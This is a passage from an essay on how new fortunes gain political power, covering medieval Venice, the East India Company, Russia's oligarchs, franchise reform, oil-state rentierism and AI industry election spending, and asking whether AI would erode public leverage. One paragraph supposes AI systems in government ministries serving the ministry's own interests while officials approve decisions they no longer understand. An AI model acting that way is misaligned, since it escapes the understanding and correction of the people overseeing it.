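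Investigative reporting probably affected Congress faster than any other protection in this period, but it has always had trouble covering its costs. Much of it now depends on non-profits such as ProPublica, which began in 2008 with money from Herbert and Marion Sandler, who made their fortune in mortgage lending. Donors can keep investigations going after readers lose interest, which might have saved the muckrakers, but they can also stop giving, and reporters may hesitate to investigate the few people rich enough to replace them.

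Rival owners have plenty of money, and they will expose each other as long as they want different things. Hearst, for example, had no stake in Standard Oil. But a newspaper owner whose fortune depends on AI has less reason to expose another AI company if the story might lead to a law that costs them both money.

Chatbots can persuade people only through what they write, which Velez and colleagues point out is a weakness in a tool for secret influence. Outsiders can ask the same questions every week and see whether the answers have changed. This costs far less than running a newspaper, so a university or a public institute could afford it. Such checks get harder as chatbots adapt to each user, because an auditor then has to imitate many different people to find out what any of them is being told.

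## Wealth and power in Venice, Britain and Russia

Most white American men kept their vote while the railroads and Standard Oil grew rich, and their representatives eventually acted against both. In medieval Venice, a group of rich families changed the rules so that nobody else could join the city's parliament. In Britain and Russia, the state brought newly rich men under control, but ordinary people gained little power in the process.

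### Venice, where rich merchants opened the government and then closed it

In theory, Venetians elected the doge, their head of state, but every doge from 810 to 1032 was related to another, and most came from three families. Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, argue that long-distance trade ended this arrangement. Trade with Constantinople and the eastern Mediterranean grew quickly from about 970 and made many merchants rich at the same time. In 1032 one of them, the silk merchant Domenico Flabanico, became doge after a revolt. From then on, doges could not appoint their successors and had to consult two judges.

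In 1172 a crowd in Venice killed a doge whose fleet had come home in disarray, and the leading merchant families set up an elected Great Council. Within twenty years the doge could do almost nothing without the council's approval. The merchants also took some power from the public, because the council reduced the popular assembly's role in choosing the doge.

Poor men could also get rich through a contract called the colleganza. An investor who stayed in Venice supplied the money, and a merchant took it abroad to trade. The investor usually received three-quarters of any profit and bore any loss. If a merchant took 300 pounds to Constantinople and doubled it, he kept 75 pounds without risking any money of his own. Zaccaria Stagnario, the grandson of a freed slave, sailed with 300 pounds of another man's money in 1199. By 1207 he held public office in Constantinople and was investing in other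 men's voyages.

Puga and Trefler took the 8,178 legible names in the surviving lists of Great Council members from 1261 to 1296 and grouped them by family. At the start, 162 families had seats, and 21 of them held half the seats. By the mid-1290s, 47 of the 162 had dropped out, and 50 new families, mostly merchants, held 13% of the seats. Even the Faliers, who had already produced two doges, fell from sixth place to seventeenth.

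The established families tried to stop this by fixing the membership. Four motions failed, but one passed in February 1297. Under it, anyone who had sat in the previous four years could return with the approval of just 12 members of the Council of Forty, a smaller body that older families controlled. Newcomers found it much harder to get in, and from 1323 a man could sit only if his father and grandfather had done so.

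Some of the excluded men rebelled. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono entered the council chamber with eleven associates while armed supporters waited outside, but someone had overheard the plot, and the authorities executed all twelve that night. A larger revolt in 1310 failed partly because a storm kept two groups of rebels from coordinating. Some historians blame personal or family quarrels for these revolts, but Puga and Trefler think the closure caused them. The ruling families responded by creating the Council of Ten, a secretive body that later formed its own police force. They had also admitted many possible opponents to the Great Council. Of its 257 families in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the closure.

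The nobles then restricted trade. During the 1320s the state took over the galleys that carried silk, spices and bullion, and let only nobles bid to operate them. A 1324 law stopped merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth, which kept out men like the young Stagnario. Puga and Trefler read 2,833 commercial documents, found 381 colleganza contracts, and matched the merchants' surnames to the council lists. They counted a merchant as a commoner if nobody in his family had sat on the council between 1261 and 1323.

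| Period | Surviving contracts | Contracts involving a commoner |
|---|---|---|
| 1241–1261 | 59 | 30 (51%) |
| 1310–1323 | 81 | 22 (27%) |
| 1324–1342 | 34 | 1 (3%) |

The table probably exaggerates how suddenly things changed in 1324. All the contracts in its last row come from one notary, who may have had unusual clients. Among his contracts, the number involving commoners fell from 7 of 44 before the law to 1 of 34 afterwards. With so few contracts, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in sixteen. Commoners also kept trading bulk goods on less profitable routes. The longer decline since the 1250s is more convincing, though no contracts survive from 1262 to 1309, the period in which the closure began.

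A few families gradually took over the galley trade too. Puga and Trefler used records of 6,959 noble marriages to show that the families at the centre of the marriage network in the fifteenth century had already been powerful on the council before 1297. Around 1500, twelve of these families held about half the galley shares. Many other nobles were poor, but they used their votes on the council to reserve government jobs for themselves. The hereditary council ruled until Napoleon's army ended the republic in 1797, so no countermeasure from inside Venice reversed the closure.

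The merchants took about sixty years to limit the doge's power, but much longer to exclude everyone else. Venice helped conquer Constantinople in 1204, which gave it colonies and made some families extremely rich, but the closure did not begin until 1297. Someone looking at Venice in 1250 could reasonably have concluded that new wealth was opening up its government. The merchants later wrote rules to protect their own lead, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns AI companies might, and their earlier support for reform gave little sign that they would.

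### The East India Company and the British state

The East India Company, to which Chesterman compares today's technology giants, owed its position to a monopoly on English trade with Asia, granted by the Crown in 1600. In 1757 its army under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. Clive predicted a yearly surplus of about £1.65 million, roughly a sixth of the British government's revenue.

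Some of the Company's men became rich and politically powerful even sooner. Clive received about £234,000 after Plassey, came home in 1760, and by 1761 was the member of Parliament for Shrewsbury, according to UK Parliament's *The East India Company and public opinion*. Other returning officials, whom critics called nabobs, bought seats in small boroughs where one patron controlled the few voters. In 1767 Lord Chesterfield offered a dealer in seats £2,500 for one for his son. The dealer told him that rich men from the East and West Indies had already bought them all, for £3,000 to £5,000 each. The dealer had a reason to exaggerate the price, but many nabobs certainly reached the Commons. GCSE History's *The 'Nabobs'*, a revision page, counts 45 by 1784, or about one member in twelve.

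History Today's *Rehabilitating the East India Company's Nabobs* quotes a 1771 magazine that defined a nabob as someone who had used fraud and cruelty to obtain "the fortune of an Asiatic prince". People feared that the nabobs would form an unbeatable East Indian group in Parliament, but the nabobs often fought each other and the Company's directors in London. In 1763 Clive spent about £100,000 on Company shares and spread them among supporters so that they could vote for his candidates as directors, but his candidates lost.

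The Company's finances collapsed in 1772, not long after a famine in Bengal that may have killed millions of people. The next year Parliament helped the Company by lending it £1.4 million and letting it ship tea directly to the American colonies on favourable terms. Parliament also took more control over it through the Regulating Act, which created a governor-general in Bengal, banned officials from accepting gifts, and made the directors show ministers their correspondence from India. Members of the Commons attacked Clive over his fortune for days that May, but the House ended by praising his services.

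The Regulating Act did little to make the directors answer to anyone. It doubled the shareholding needed for a vote to £1,000, which made it more expensive to create votes as Clive had done. Six directors now left office each year and could stand again after a year out. But according to *The East India Company 1784-1834* (Philips, 1940), the serving directors published a list of recommended candidates, who almost always won, so directors effectively served for life.

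In 1783 the government of Charles James Fox and Lord North tried to give control of the Company to commissioners named by Parliament. The bill passed the Commons easily. The Company campaigned against it, but King George III did more to defeat it. He let the lords know that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy, and the House of Lords rejected it. The king then dismissed the government and appointed William Pitt, who won the 1784 election with help from the Company's supporters.

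Pitt's own India Act of 1784 left the Company in place but put a government Board of Control over its political business. Shareholders had been able to overturn the directors' decisions, but they no longer could when the Board agreed with the directors. The Company kept its trade and most of its power to appoint people to jobs in India. Pitt kept all twenty-four directors because, he said, so large a group would be harder for politicians to influence.

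Politicians still influenced the election of East India Company directors. Philips describes how Henry Dundas, who led the Board of Control, used ministers' influence with shareholders to help his preferred candidates become directors. Charles Grant won a place in 1794 after campaigning for two months, while other candidates often declared themselves four or five years ahead. Sweny Toone, a retired officer who stood in 1798, listed his supporters as 21 directors, Dundas, the Treasury, much of the shipping industry and his own friends. According to the summary in UCL's *Annotated Guide to a Selection of East India Company Histories*, Lucy Sutherland found in her history of the Company that it and Westminster politics affected each other.

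The 1784 Act therefore stopped the Company's shareholders from setting policy in India against ministers' wishes, but it also joined the Company to the state. Over the next fifty years the Company lost its trading privileges and became the ruling power in India. The Act condemned wars of conquest, yet some of the largest came after 1798 under Lord Wellesley, a governor-general whom Pitt's government had chosen.

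Britain passed its first effective countermeasure 19 years after the East India Company gained the Bengal revenues, about the same lag as for American railroad rates. But the taxpayers of Bengal had no vote before or after the Act. When the British government took over from the Company in 1858, following a large rebellion, it put Indians under a minister in London instead of a board of directors.

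### Russia's loans for shares

Most of Russia's best-known businessmen of the 1990s, the oligarchs, started out in banking and trade in the years before the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. By 1995 the government badly needed cash. It had budgeted for about $1.9 billion from selling state companies that year but had raised about $36 million by September. Parliament had also banned the sale of shares in oil companies. To get round the ban, the banker Vladimir Potanin suggested that businessmen lend the government money and hold shares in state companies as security. If the government did not repay them by September 1996, they could sell the shares.

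The Russian government borrowed about $800 million against shares in twelve companies and did not repay it. Euromoney's *The communist spectre* reported at the time that few people expected it to. The lenders mostly sold the shares to themselves in auctions they helped run. *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010) describes the first auction, which was held in a remote Siberian town for the right to lend against 40% of the oil company Surgutneftegaz. The local airport closed that day, and the company's own pension fund won.

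Treisman agrees that Russia's auctions of shares in state companies looked corrupt, but he disputes most of the rest of the usual story, in which President Boris Yeltsin gave the oligarchs the best of Russian industry in return for help with the 1996 election. The shares sold were worth no more than about 10% of the Russian stock market. The oligarchs who won Yukos, Sibneft and Norilsk Nickel paid about $185 million less than the market price. The Soviet-era managers of Lukoil and Surgutneftegaz, who bought shares in companies they already ran, paid $542 million less. State companies in other countries have sold at an average discount of about 34%, and of the three oligarch purchases, only Yukos had a larger discount.

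The buyers also took a real risk, since the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, might have won the election and cancelled the deals. The financier George Soros reportedly advised the oligarch Boris Berezovsky not to buy. Treisman adds that the oligarchs ran their companies well. Between 1999 and 2003, oil output rose by 62% at the companies they had bought, compared with 15% at state-owned ones.

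Treisman's figures probably understate what the oligarchs gained, because he values their shares at the price of a small holding when they were buying control. Small shareholders in Russia had good reason to fear that whoever took control would cheat them, and Treisman describes how the oligarchs forced out minority shareholders. That fear lowered the market price of shares without reducing the value of control.

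The buyers had a strong interest in Yeltsin's victory because they lent the money before the election and could take the shares only after it. They supported his campaign with money, staff and television, and he beat Zyuganov by about 54% to 40% in July. But Yeltsin may have had most of this support even without the shares. Vladimir Gusinsky won nothing in the auctions, yet his channel, NTV, campaigned for Yeltsin because he too feared the Communists. Nobody can say how many votes the oligarchs added, since Yeltsin could also use the whole state apparatus, but Yegor Gaidar, a former prime minister, thought Zyuganov might have been unbeatable without the scheme.

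Potanin became deputy prime minister within a year of the first auctions. Berezovsky, who also got a government post, boasted that he and six other bankers controlled half the Russian economy. Treisman calculates that the revenue of their main industrial companies was about 6% of national income, and doubts that their true share could have exceeded 15%. In 1997 the government sold shares in a telecommunications company at a high price in an honest auction. Berezovsky and Gusinsky used the media they owned to attack the reformers, but they did not reverse the result. According to Treisman, the oligarchs lost nearly all their main political fights in these years.

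The Soviet-era managers had done better and attracted less attention. In the early 1990s, their lobbying kept Russian oil and gas prices far below world prices for years, so anyone who could buy at home and sell abroad made enormous profits. Viktor Chernomyrdin, the last Soviet gas minister, turned the gas industry into a single company, Gazprom, and then oversaw its privatisation as prime minister. Men like him had political power before they had wealth, and they used public office to get rich.

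### How the Russian state took control back

Vladimir Putin became president in 2000 and let business leaders know they could keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. Police arrested Gusinsky that June, and by the next spring state-controlled Gazprom had taken over NTV. Berezovsky went into exile. Potanin caused no trouble and kept Norilsk Nickel.

Mikhail Khodorkovsky controlled Yukos, an oil company worth about $33 billion in 2003. He gave money to opposition parties, lobbied parliament against higher oil taxes, and in February 2003 complained to Putin at a televised meeting about official corruption. Armed officers arrested him that October, and a court later sent him to prison for fraud and tax evasion. The government also sent Yukos enormous tax bills and forced the sale of its main oil-producing unit, which ended up with the state oil company Rosneft.

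This countermeasure worked in the narrow sense that it reduced rich people's political influence, about eight years after the auctions. Few Russian businessmen openly opposed Putin after 2003. Before then, they had competed with each other and owned television channels that criticised the government, but none of the independence they lost passed to voters. In 2004 Putin ended the direct election of regional governors. Businessmen from the security services who were close to him also targeted the companies that the oligarchs had built, so officials could again use public office to get rich.

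Putin might have taken these powers even without oligarchs to defeat, since authoritarian leaders strengthened their hold in most of post-Soviet Eurasia (Logvinenko 2018). But the oligarchs made his task easier, because many Russians believed the oligarchs had stolen their companies and so supported an attack on them. Voters who cheered Khodorkovsky's arrest had no say in what the state then did with Yukos.

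### What three chosen cases can show

| Case | Fortune | First documented favour | First effective countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venetian merchants | From about 970, with the largest after 1204 | 1032 for merchants in general, 1297 for the established families | None before the conquest of 1797 |
| East India Company and its officials | 1757–65 | 1761 for Clive's seat, 1773 for the Company's loan and tea concession | 1784 |
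| Russian oligarchs | About 1988–95 | 1995 | 2000–03 |

These dates involve the same kinds of judgement as the American ones. For example, the table leaves out the Company's monopoly of 1600 because it came long before the Bengal fortunes. Counting it would put the favour before the fortunes, as with the Pacific railroads.

More seriously, all three cases, like the American ones, are famous because rich people did gain power. An average of the three lags would not show how often new wealth becomes political power, or how long it usually takes. To find that out, researchers would have to list all the new fortunes of a given size in some place and period, then count how many of their owners gained lasting influence. Treisman's paper gives a rough idea of what such a count might look like. Of the seven bankers in Berezovsky's boast, only three won anything in the loans-for-shares auctions, and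 two of the others complained angrily about being left out.

The institutions also differed too much for the lags to be comparable. A rich Venetian could join the body that made the laws and vote to change them. A nabob could buy a seat in Parliament, but he was only one of 558 members. The Russian oligarchs depended on a president who could give them companies and whose successor could take them away. None of these places had the American mix of wide male suffrage, independent courts and separate state governments. That mix slowed reformers, but it would also have made it hard for one man to seize Standard Oil.

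Even so, these few cases show that wealth can turn into political power quickly or slowly. Potanin went from bidding for a state company to helping run the government in less than a year, while Venice's richest families took about a century to close the council.

Britain and Russia also show that a government can defeat the rich without giving citizens more power. British ministers took over the Company's political decisions, and Putin's government took over Yukos's oil fields. If a government took control of a leading AI company in the same way, the company's owners would lose their influence, but officials would gain its income and its AI systems. It might then be harder for voters to remove the government than it had been to regulate the owners.

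## What forced the reforms, and whether AI would weaken it

Between about 1830 and 1920, ordinary people in much of Europe and the United States gained votes, shorter working hours and taxes on the rich, even though rich men dominated most of the parliaments that passed these reforms. Those men may have given way because they needed workers and soldiers or feared a revolt, in which case AI could remove the reason for rich people to give way again. The precedent applies more easily to AI if they gave way because they lost elections.

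### The vote as a way to prevent revolution

Rich men extended the vote even though new voters were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich did so because they feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises of payment. Workers could seriously threaten revolt only in unusual years, and once the danger passed, the rich could stop paying them.

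Suppose a revolution would be worth £5 a year to each worker, and the rich can afford to pay each worker £10 a year. If workers can threaten revolt only one year in ten, a promise to pay them in those years is worth about £1 a year, so they revolt. If they have the vote, they can tax the rich and collect £10 every year, so they have no reason to revolt. But if they can threaten revolt nine years in ten, the promise is worth about £9 a year, and the rich can prevent a revolution without giving them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the best-developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state so early.

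In this model, rich people who never face a threat concede nothing. Anyone who still lacks the vote when AI replaces workers and soldiers might therefore never get it. The model implies less about existing democracies, because it assumes that people never lose the vote once they have it.

One way to test the theory is to check whether revolutions abroad frightened governments into reform. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* cites 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, studied Europe from 1820 to 1938. Each additional revolutionary event was associated with a 2-point rise in the percentage of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75% higher odds of a major voting reform.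 The pattern held after they allowed for income, education, war and other likely causes. But a revolution abroad might also encourage peaceful reformers, so the pattern does not prove that fear caused the reforms.

In March 1831, Britain's House of Commons voted 302 to 301 for a bill to extend the vote and give seats to the new industrial cities. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, compared members from places with different amounts of unrest. Riots in the countryside had no influence on how members voted, riots in towns had some, and petitions and peaceful meetings had more. Members also tended to support the bill if their county would gain seats. Because the majority was a single vote, each of these influences was probably large enough to decide the result.

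Aidt and Franck found that rural riots helped reformers win the general election that followed. Saiegh (2024) reanalysed the data in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* and concluded that the evidence does not support this. Still, comparing members of Parliament cannot reveal a fear they all shared. The prime minister, Charles Grey, told the House of Lords that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution", so fear may have produced the bill even if it did not decide many votes.

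Russia's government created local assemblies in the 1860s, after it freed the serfs. Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2016) found that peasants got fewer seats in districts where they had rebelled more often. This fits the model's odd prediction that people who can often threaten revolt are less likely to get political rights. But the assemblies' later actions for peasants did not fit the idea that seats worked as a lasting promise.

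In 1919, two years after the Russian Revolution, the Bolsheviks invited radical parties and unions from some countries to join a new international organisation for spreading revolution. The political scientists Magnus Rasmussen and Carl Henrik Knutsen used the invitations as a sign of where the rich had most to fear, and found that working hours fell further in those countries. Norway, whose Labour Party joined, passed an eight-hour day in 1919. Norway had stayed neutral in the First World War, so its government was not repaying soldiers for fighting. However, the Bolsheviks presumably invited the strongest labour movements, which might have won shorter hours anyway.

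### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

Soldiers had leverage too. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that mass armies did more than the spread of voting to raise taxes on the rich. In countries that mobilised for the First World War, the top income tax rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% after mobilisation, according to New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*.

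*Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?* explains heavy wartime taxes on the rich in terms of fairness. When a government forces poor men to risk their lives while factory owners profit from war orders, taxing the owners heavily looks like compensation. It argues that this reasoning wins more support than two other common arguments, that everyone should pay the same rate and that people should pay what they can afford. High inequality alone has not usually been enough to bring about heavy taxes on the rich.

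The American income tax fits this only in part. Voters and state legislatures made the tax possible before the war, but the top rate was only 15% in 1916, the year before the country started drafting men. Congress raised it to 77% by 1918, which it could not have done if it had still needed a constitutional amendment first. In a review summarised by Legal History Blog (2018), Ajay Mehrotra criticises Scheve and Stasavage for neglecting such pre-war groundwork.

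In *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, a Stanford FSI interview about the book he wrote with Stasavage, Scheve says that future wars are more likely to involve drones and professional soldiers than mass armies, so he does not expect very high tax rates to return. His surveys found that only a minority of Americans wanted a radically more progressive tax. By this account, military technology had weakened one source of the public's leverage before AI replaced many workers. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich* reports that he and Stasavage see some room for taxing the rich as compensation without a war, if campaigners can point to other ways the state has favoured them. Special exemptions for AI companies might count as such favouritism.

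### Strikes, votes and rival businesses in the United States

Fear of revolution explains less about American reform, since most white men already had the vote. American workers often went on strike, but the government's first response was usually force. A railroad strike in 1877 spread to many cities, and about a hundred people died. States then built armouries and strengthened their militias. When railroad workers struck in support of the Pullman company's employees in 1894, federal judges ordered them to stop, President Grover Cleveland sent troops, and the union's leader went to prison.

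Strikers did better when the country urgently needed their work. In 1902 about 140,000 Pennsylvania coal miners struck for five months. With winter coming, Theodore Roosevelt pressed the mine owners to accept arbitration, and the miners got a 10% raise. In 1916 four unions threatened to stop the country's trains, and Congress passed an eight-hour day for train crews before the strike began. That law depended on workers' ability to withhold labour more clearly than any other national reform of the period.

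Different groups supported the reforms aimed at rich men's political power, including the Granger farmers, the oil producers who petitioned against rebates, and middle-class readers angered by the insurance scandal. None of them had to threaten to stop work, though many had businesses or savings of their own.

Between 1911 and 1920, most states passed workers' compensation laws, which gave injured workers a fixed payment without a lawsuit. Many employers supported these laws because juries had started awarding injured workers larger and less predictable sums.

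| Reform | Main pressure behind it | Did it depend on workers' or soldiers' leverage? |
|---|---|---|
| Railroad regulation, 1887 and 1906 | Farmers' votes and businesses that shipped goods | Very little |
| Sherman Act, 1890 | Voters and small businesses | Very little |
| Ban on corporate gifts, 1907 | Voters, after the insurance scandal | No |
| Income tax amendment, 1913 | Voters and state legislatures | No |
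| Direct election of senators, 1913 | Voters, through state primaries | No |
| Workers' compensation, from 1911 | Unions, voters and employers | Partly |
| Eight-hour day for train crews, 1916 | The threat of a strike | Yes |
| Very high income tax rates, 1917–18 | The war and the draft | Yes |

The sorting is rough, because a member of Congress who feared unrest could have voted for any of these laws. But it suggests that AI would most directly threaten the kind of pressure behind labour laws and wartime taxes. Votes and rival businesses were the main forces behind the laws against converting wealth into political power.

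Rival businesses could still check the power of AI companies. A bank or car maker that buys AI wants low prices, as oil producers who shipped by rail did, and it can afford lobbyists. This check would weaken if AI companies took over their customers' industries, as in the route Carvalho describes.

Votes are less secure than the table implies. Black men in the South had a constitutional right to vote from 1870, and white landowners depended heavily on their labour. Southern states still took the vote from most of them, using poll taxes, literacy tests and violence. In Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. The men could not safely organise to withhold their labour, and the federal government did not step in. Being needed is not enough to protect a group's vote, so Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that people who have the vote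 will keep it can fail.

### The intelligence curse and the oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* that AI would remove leverage from almost everyone at once. Their reasoning is close to the gradual disempowerment argument but focuses on where governments and companies get their income. If AI does the work, for example, a government gains no extra tax revenue from building schools.

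Drago and Laine compare this future with life in oil-funded rentier states. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average developed country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If governments came to rely that heavily on taxes from AI companies, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

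They expect AI to be worse than oil in some ways. Oil runs out, so even a dictator has some reason to prepare his people for other work, but AI keeps improving. Oil states also need people to run ministries and serve in the army, and AI could eventually do those jobs.

The evidence on whether oil makes countries less democratic is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. But oil-dependent countries can differ from others in many ways besides oil, so Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed each country over time, in some cases back to 1800. They found no long-run tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals.

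Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that looking at the whole period together hides a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poor countries. Then governments took over the oil fields and kept the money, and Ross and Andersen found that oil did help dictators stay in power after that. Their explanation fits both sets of results, but it relies on a few recent decades in which much else changed. If they are right, the danger depends on how directly rulers receive the income. A government that owned the leading AI company would resemble an oil state after 1980 more than a government that taxed many competing companies would.

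Oil also seems to do less harm where democracy came first. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy and capable officials when it found oil, and has since saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. The comparison with oil is therefore a stronger warning for people living under dictatorships than for Americans or Europeans.

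Dictatorships with similar oil wealth have differed widely in how much their people benefited. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from oil and gas between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the oil money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a serious rebellion, which gave him a strong reason to win people over.

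Unfortunately, AI might take away the leverage people get from being able to revolt. Drago and Laine expect governments with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to detect and defeat nearly any uprising. They add that a ruler who spends money on his people out of fear can stop when the fear passes. Acemoglu and Robinson make the same point about promises. No oil state has ever been able to do without human soldiers and police, so there is no precedent for how a ruler would behave if he could.

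### Why votes, shares and taxes might be enough

People who lose their jobs to AI could still be protected by their votes, by shares they own in the companies that profit, and by taxes on those companies that fund part of their income. Each is stronger than it may first appear.

Voters in a democracy need only a majority, not a strike or a revolt, to get a share of the profits. If most people lose their wages, a very large majority will want that share. The cost to the rich could also be small. If AI made the economy ten times larger, a tax of 5% of national income would raise half as much as the whole country earns today. An AI billionaire might rather pay that than risk his fortune fighting the voters.

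Ownership could protect people even from a government that did not care about them. Many workers already own shares through their pensions, and AI advisers could help them choose investments as well as any professional. The law could also keep owners responsible. *How to Count AIs* proposes requiring companies run by AI to have identifiable human owners. This would stop AI systems from quietly becoming the only owners, though it would not spread ownership widely.

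Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers who proposed the gradual disempowerment argument, is not convinced. He points out that a fund that tries to own a little of everything may miss the new companies that grow fastest during a rapid change. Founders and early investors often make much of their money before the public can buy shares. Shares also pay out only as long as a state enforces property rights, and benefits only as long as it collects and distributes taxes. As people rely more on shares and benefits, they depend more on the state while it depends less on them. Someone who loses their dividends after AI has taken the jobs can't earn a wage instead, as a worker who loses their savings can.

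Kulveit also doubts that the vote would keep its value. AI systems in a ministry might serve the ministry's interests more than those of the minister or the voters, and officials would approve decisions they no longer understood. He compares this with Britain's tax authority, which collects money in the king's name although the king has little say over it. The comparison is imperfect because English kings lost much of their power after Parliament's supporters fought and executed one king and overthrew another, not just through gradual change. And if voters' AI advisers were as good as the ministry's, they could warn voters about what the ministry was doing.

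Alaska shows that a payment can shrink even when everyone who receives it can vote. The state has paid residents a yearly share of its oil fund since 1982. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court let the cut stand. Two years later, voters elected a governor who promised to restore the full amount, but the legislature would not fund it. Voters have kept the yearly payment going, but they could not make the state follow its formula for the amount.

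Alaskans also had jobs to fall back on. The replies to Drago and Laine are most convincing for the period before most people lose their wages, when voters would still have several kinds of leverage to create a fund or a tax. After that, they would have only the vote to defend it. Kulveit's doubts apply mainly to this later period, which no democracy has yet experienced.

### Proposals for new leverage

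Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) suggest in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that information could give people something new to withhold. AI companies need writing, research and other data to build their systems, but a single writer can rarely charge much because anyone can copy information almost for free. Vincent and colleagues want journalists, scientists, artists and ordinary users to form organisations that negotiate together over payment and how companies use their data.

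Such organisations might break antitrust law, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments to clarify that they are legal. American unions had the same problem. In 1908 the Supreme Court applied the Sherman Act to a hat makers' union that had organised a boycott. Six years later Congress tried to protect unions in the Clayton Act, but the Court read the protection narrowly, and unions did not get secure legal rights until the 1930s. Data organisations that had to wait as long might win their rights after AI companies had stopped needing their data.

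A data strike would also work more slowly than a coal strike. When miners stopped work in 1902, coal production stopped, but if writers withheld their new work, existing AI models would keep running. Companies could also buy data from people who hadn't joined the strike or generate it with AI. Writers would have the most leverage over information that existing models could not have been trained on, such as this week's news or the results of new experiments.

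In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest taxing AI services and paying rebates to the public. They worry that a later government could withhold the money, so they also propose giving each citizen a digital key to a portion of AI chips. Only that citizen could switch on those chips or lease them to someone else. People could then withhold computing power much as workers withhold labour.

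Refusing to lease out computing power would disrupt AI more directly than a data strike, because AI systems stop when their chips do. But each person's share would be tiny, so if a million of 250 million key holders refused, 99.6% of the shared computing power would still be available. Key holders would need something like unions, and savings to live on while they held out. Poor people in particular might lease their shares to the first company that offered cash, as many Russians quickly sold the privatisation vouchers their government gave them in 1992.

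Someone would also have to protect the locks. A miner who walks out takes his labour with him, but the chips would stay in a data centre, and the company running it might bypass the keys or install new chips without them. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues would still depend on a government willing to stop the company, and on voters able to replace a government that wasn't.

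## What AI companies' political money has achieved so far

AI companies and their investors began spending heavily on American elections in 2025. Most Americans still had jobs and could vote, so the results of this spending show how much political money can do while the public keeps most of its leverage.

### The cryptocurrency example

The AI groups copied a method from the cryptocurrency industry. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes it as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who want regulation, and giving money to possible allies in both parties. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, and its affiliates spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections. Most of Fairshake's money came from the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

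About $10 million of this paid for advertisements that attacked Katie Porter without mentioning cryptocurrency. She lost California's Senate primary. Another $40 million went toward defeating Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. When he lost, Fairshake said that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). But Brown lost by less than 4 points in a state that Trump won by 11, so he might well have lost without Fairshake's involvement.

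In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on cryptocurrency. It gave a clear legal status to stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to stay worth a dollar, and required their issuers to hold safe assets in reserve. The Senate passed it 68 to 30 and the House 308 to 122. Supporters included Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, two new Democratic senators whom Fairshake had helped with about $10 million each.

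The Democrats who voted for the bill might have done so anyway. The president supported it and his family had a crypto business, and 71 House Democrats had already voted in May 2024 for another bill the industry liked. But Fairshake only needed undecided Democrats to believe that opposing the industry was dangerous, and Brown's defeat made that easy to believe.

The GENIUS Act became law about nineteen months after Fairshake announced its first large fund, and about four years after the boom of 2021 created many of the crypto fortunes. In 2026 Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat. The crypto industry spent $64 million against him, its most ever on one race, but he won. White argues that members of Congress now have much less reason to fear Fairshake. The GENIUS Act is still law, though, so Fairshake may have secured a gain that lasts much longer than the year or two in which Congress feared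 it.

### Two networks that want different rules

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), its largest donors include Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarises the industry's usual argument that fifty sets of rules would slow development and help China.

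Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic is its most important backer and has given more than $20 million to a non-profit in the network. Sledge reports that Anthropic bars the non-profit from spending that money on elections, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to Public First. The restriction may matter less than it seems to, because a group with one donor paying for its policy work can ask other donors to pay for campaigns.

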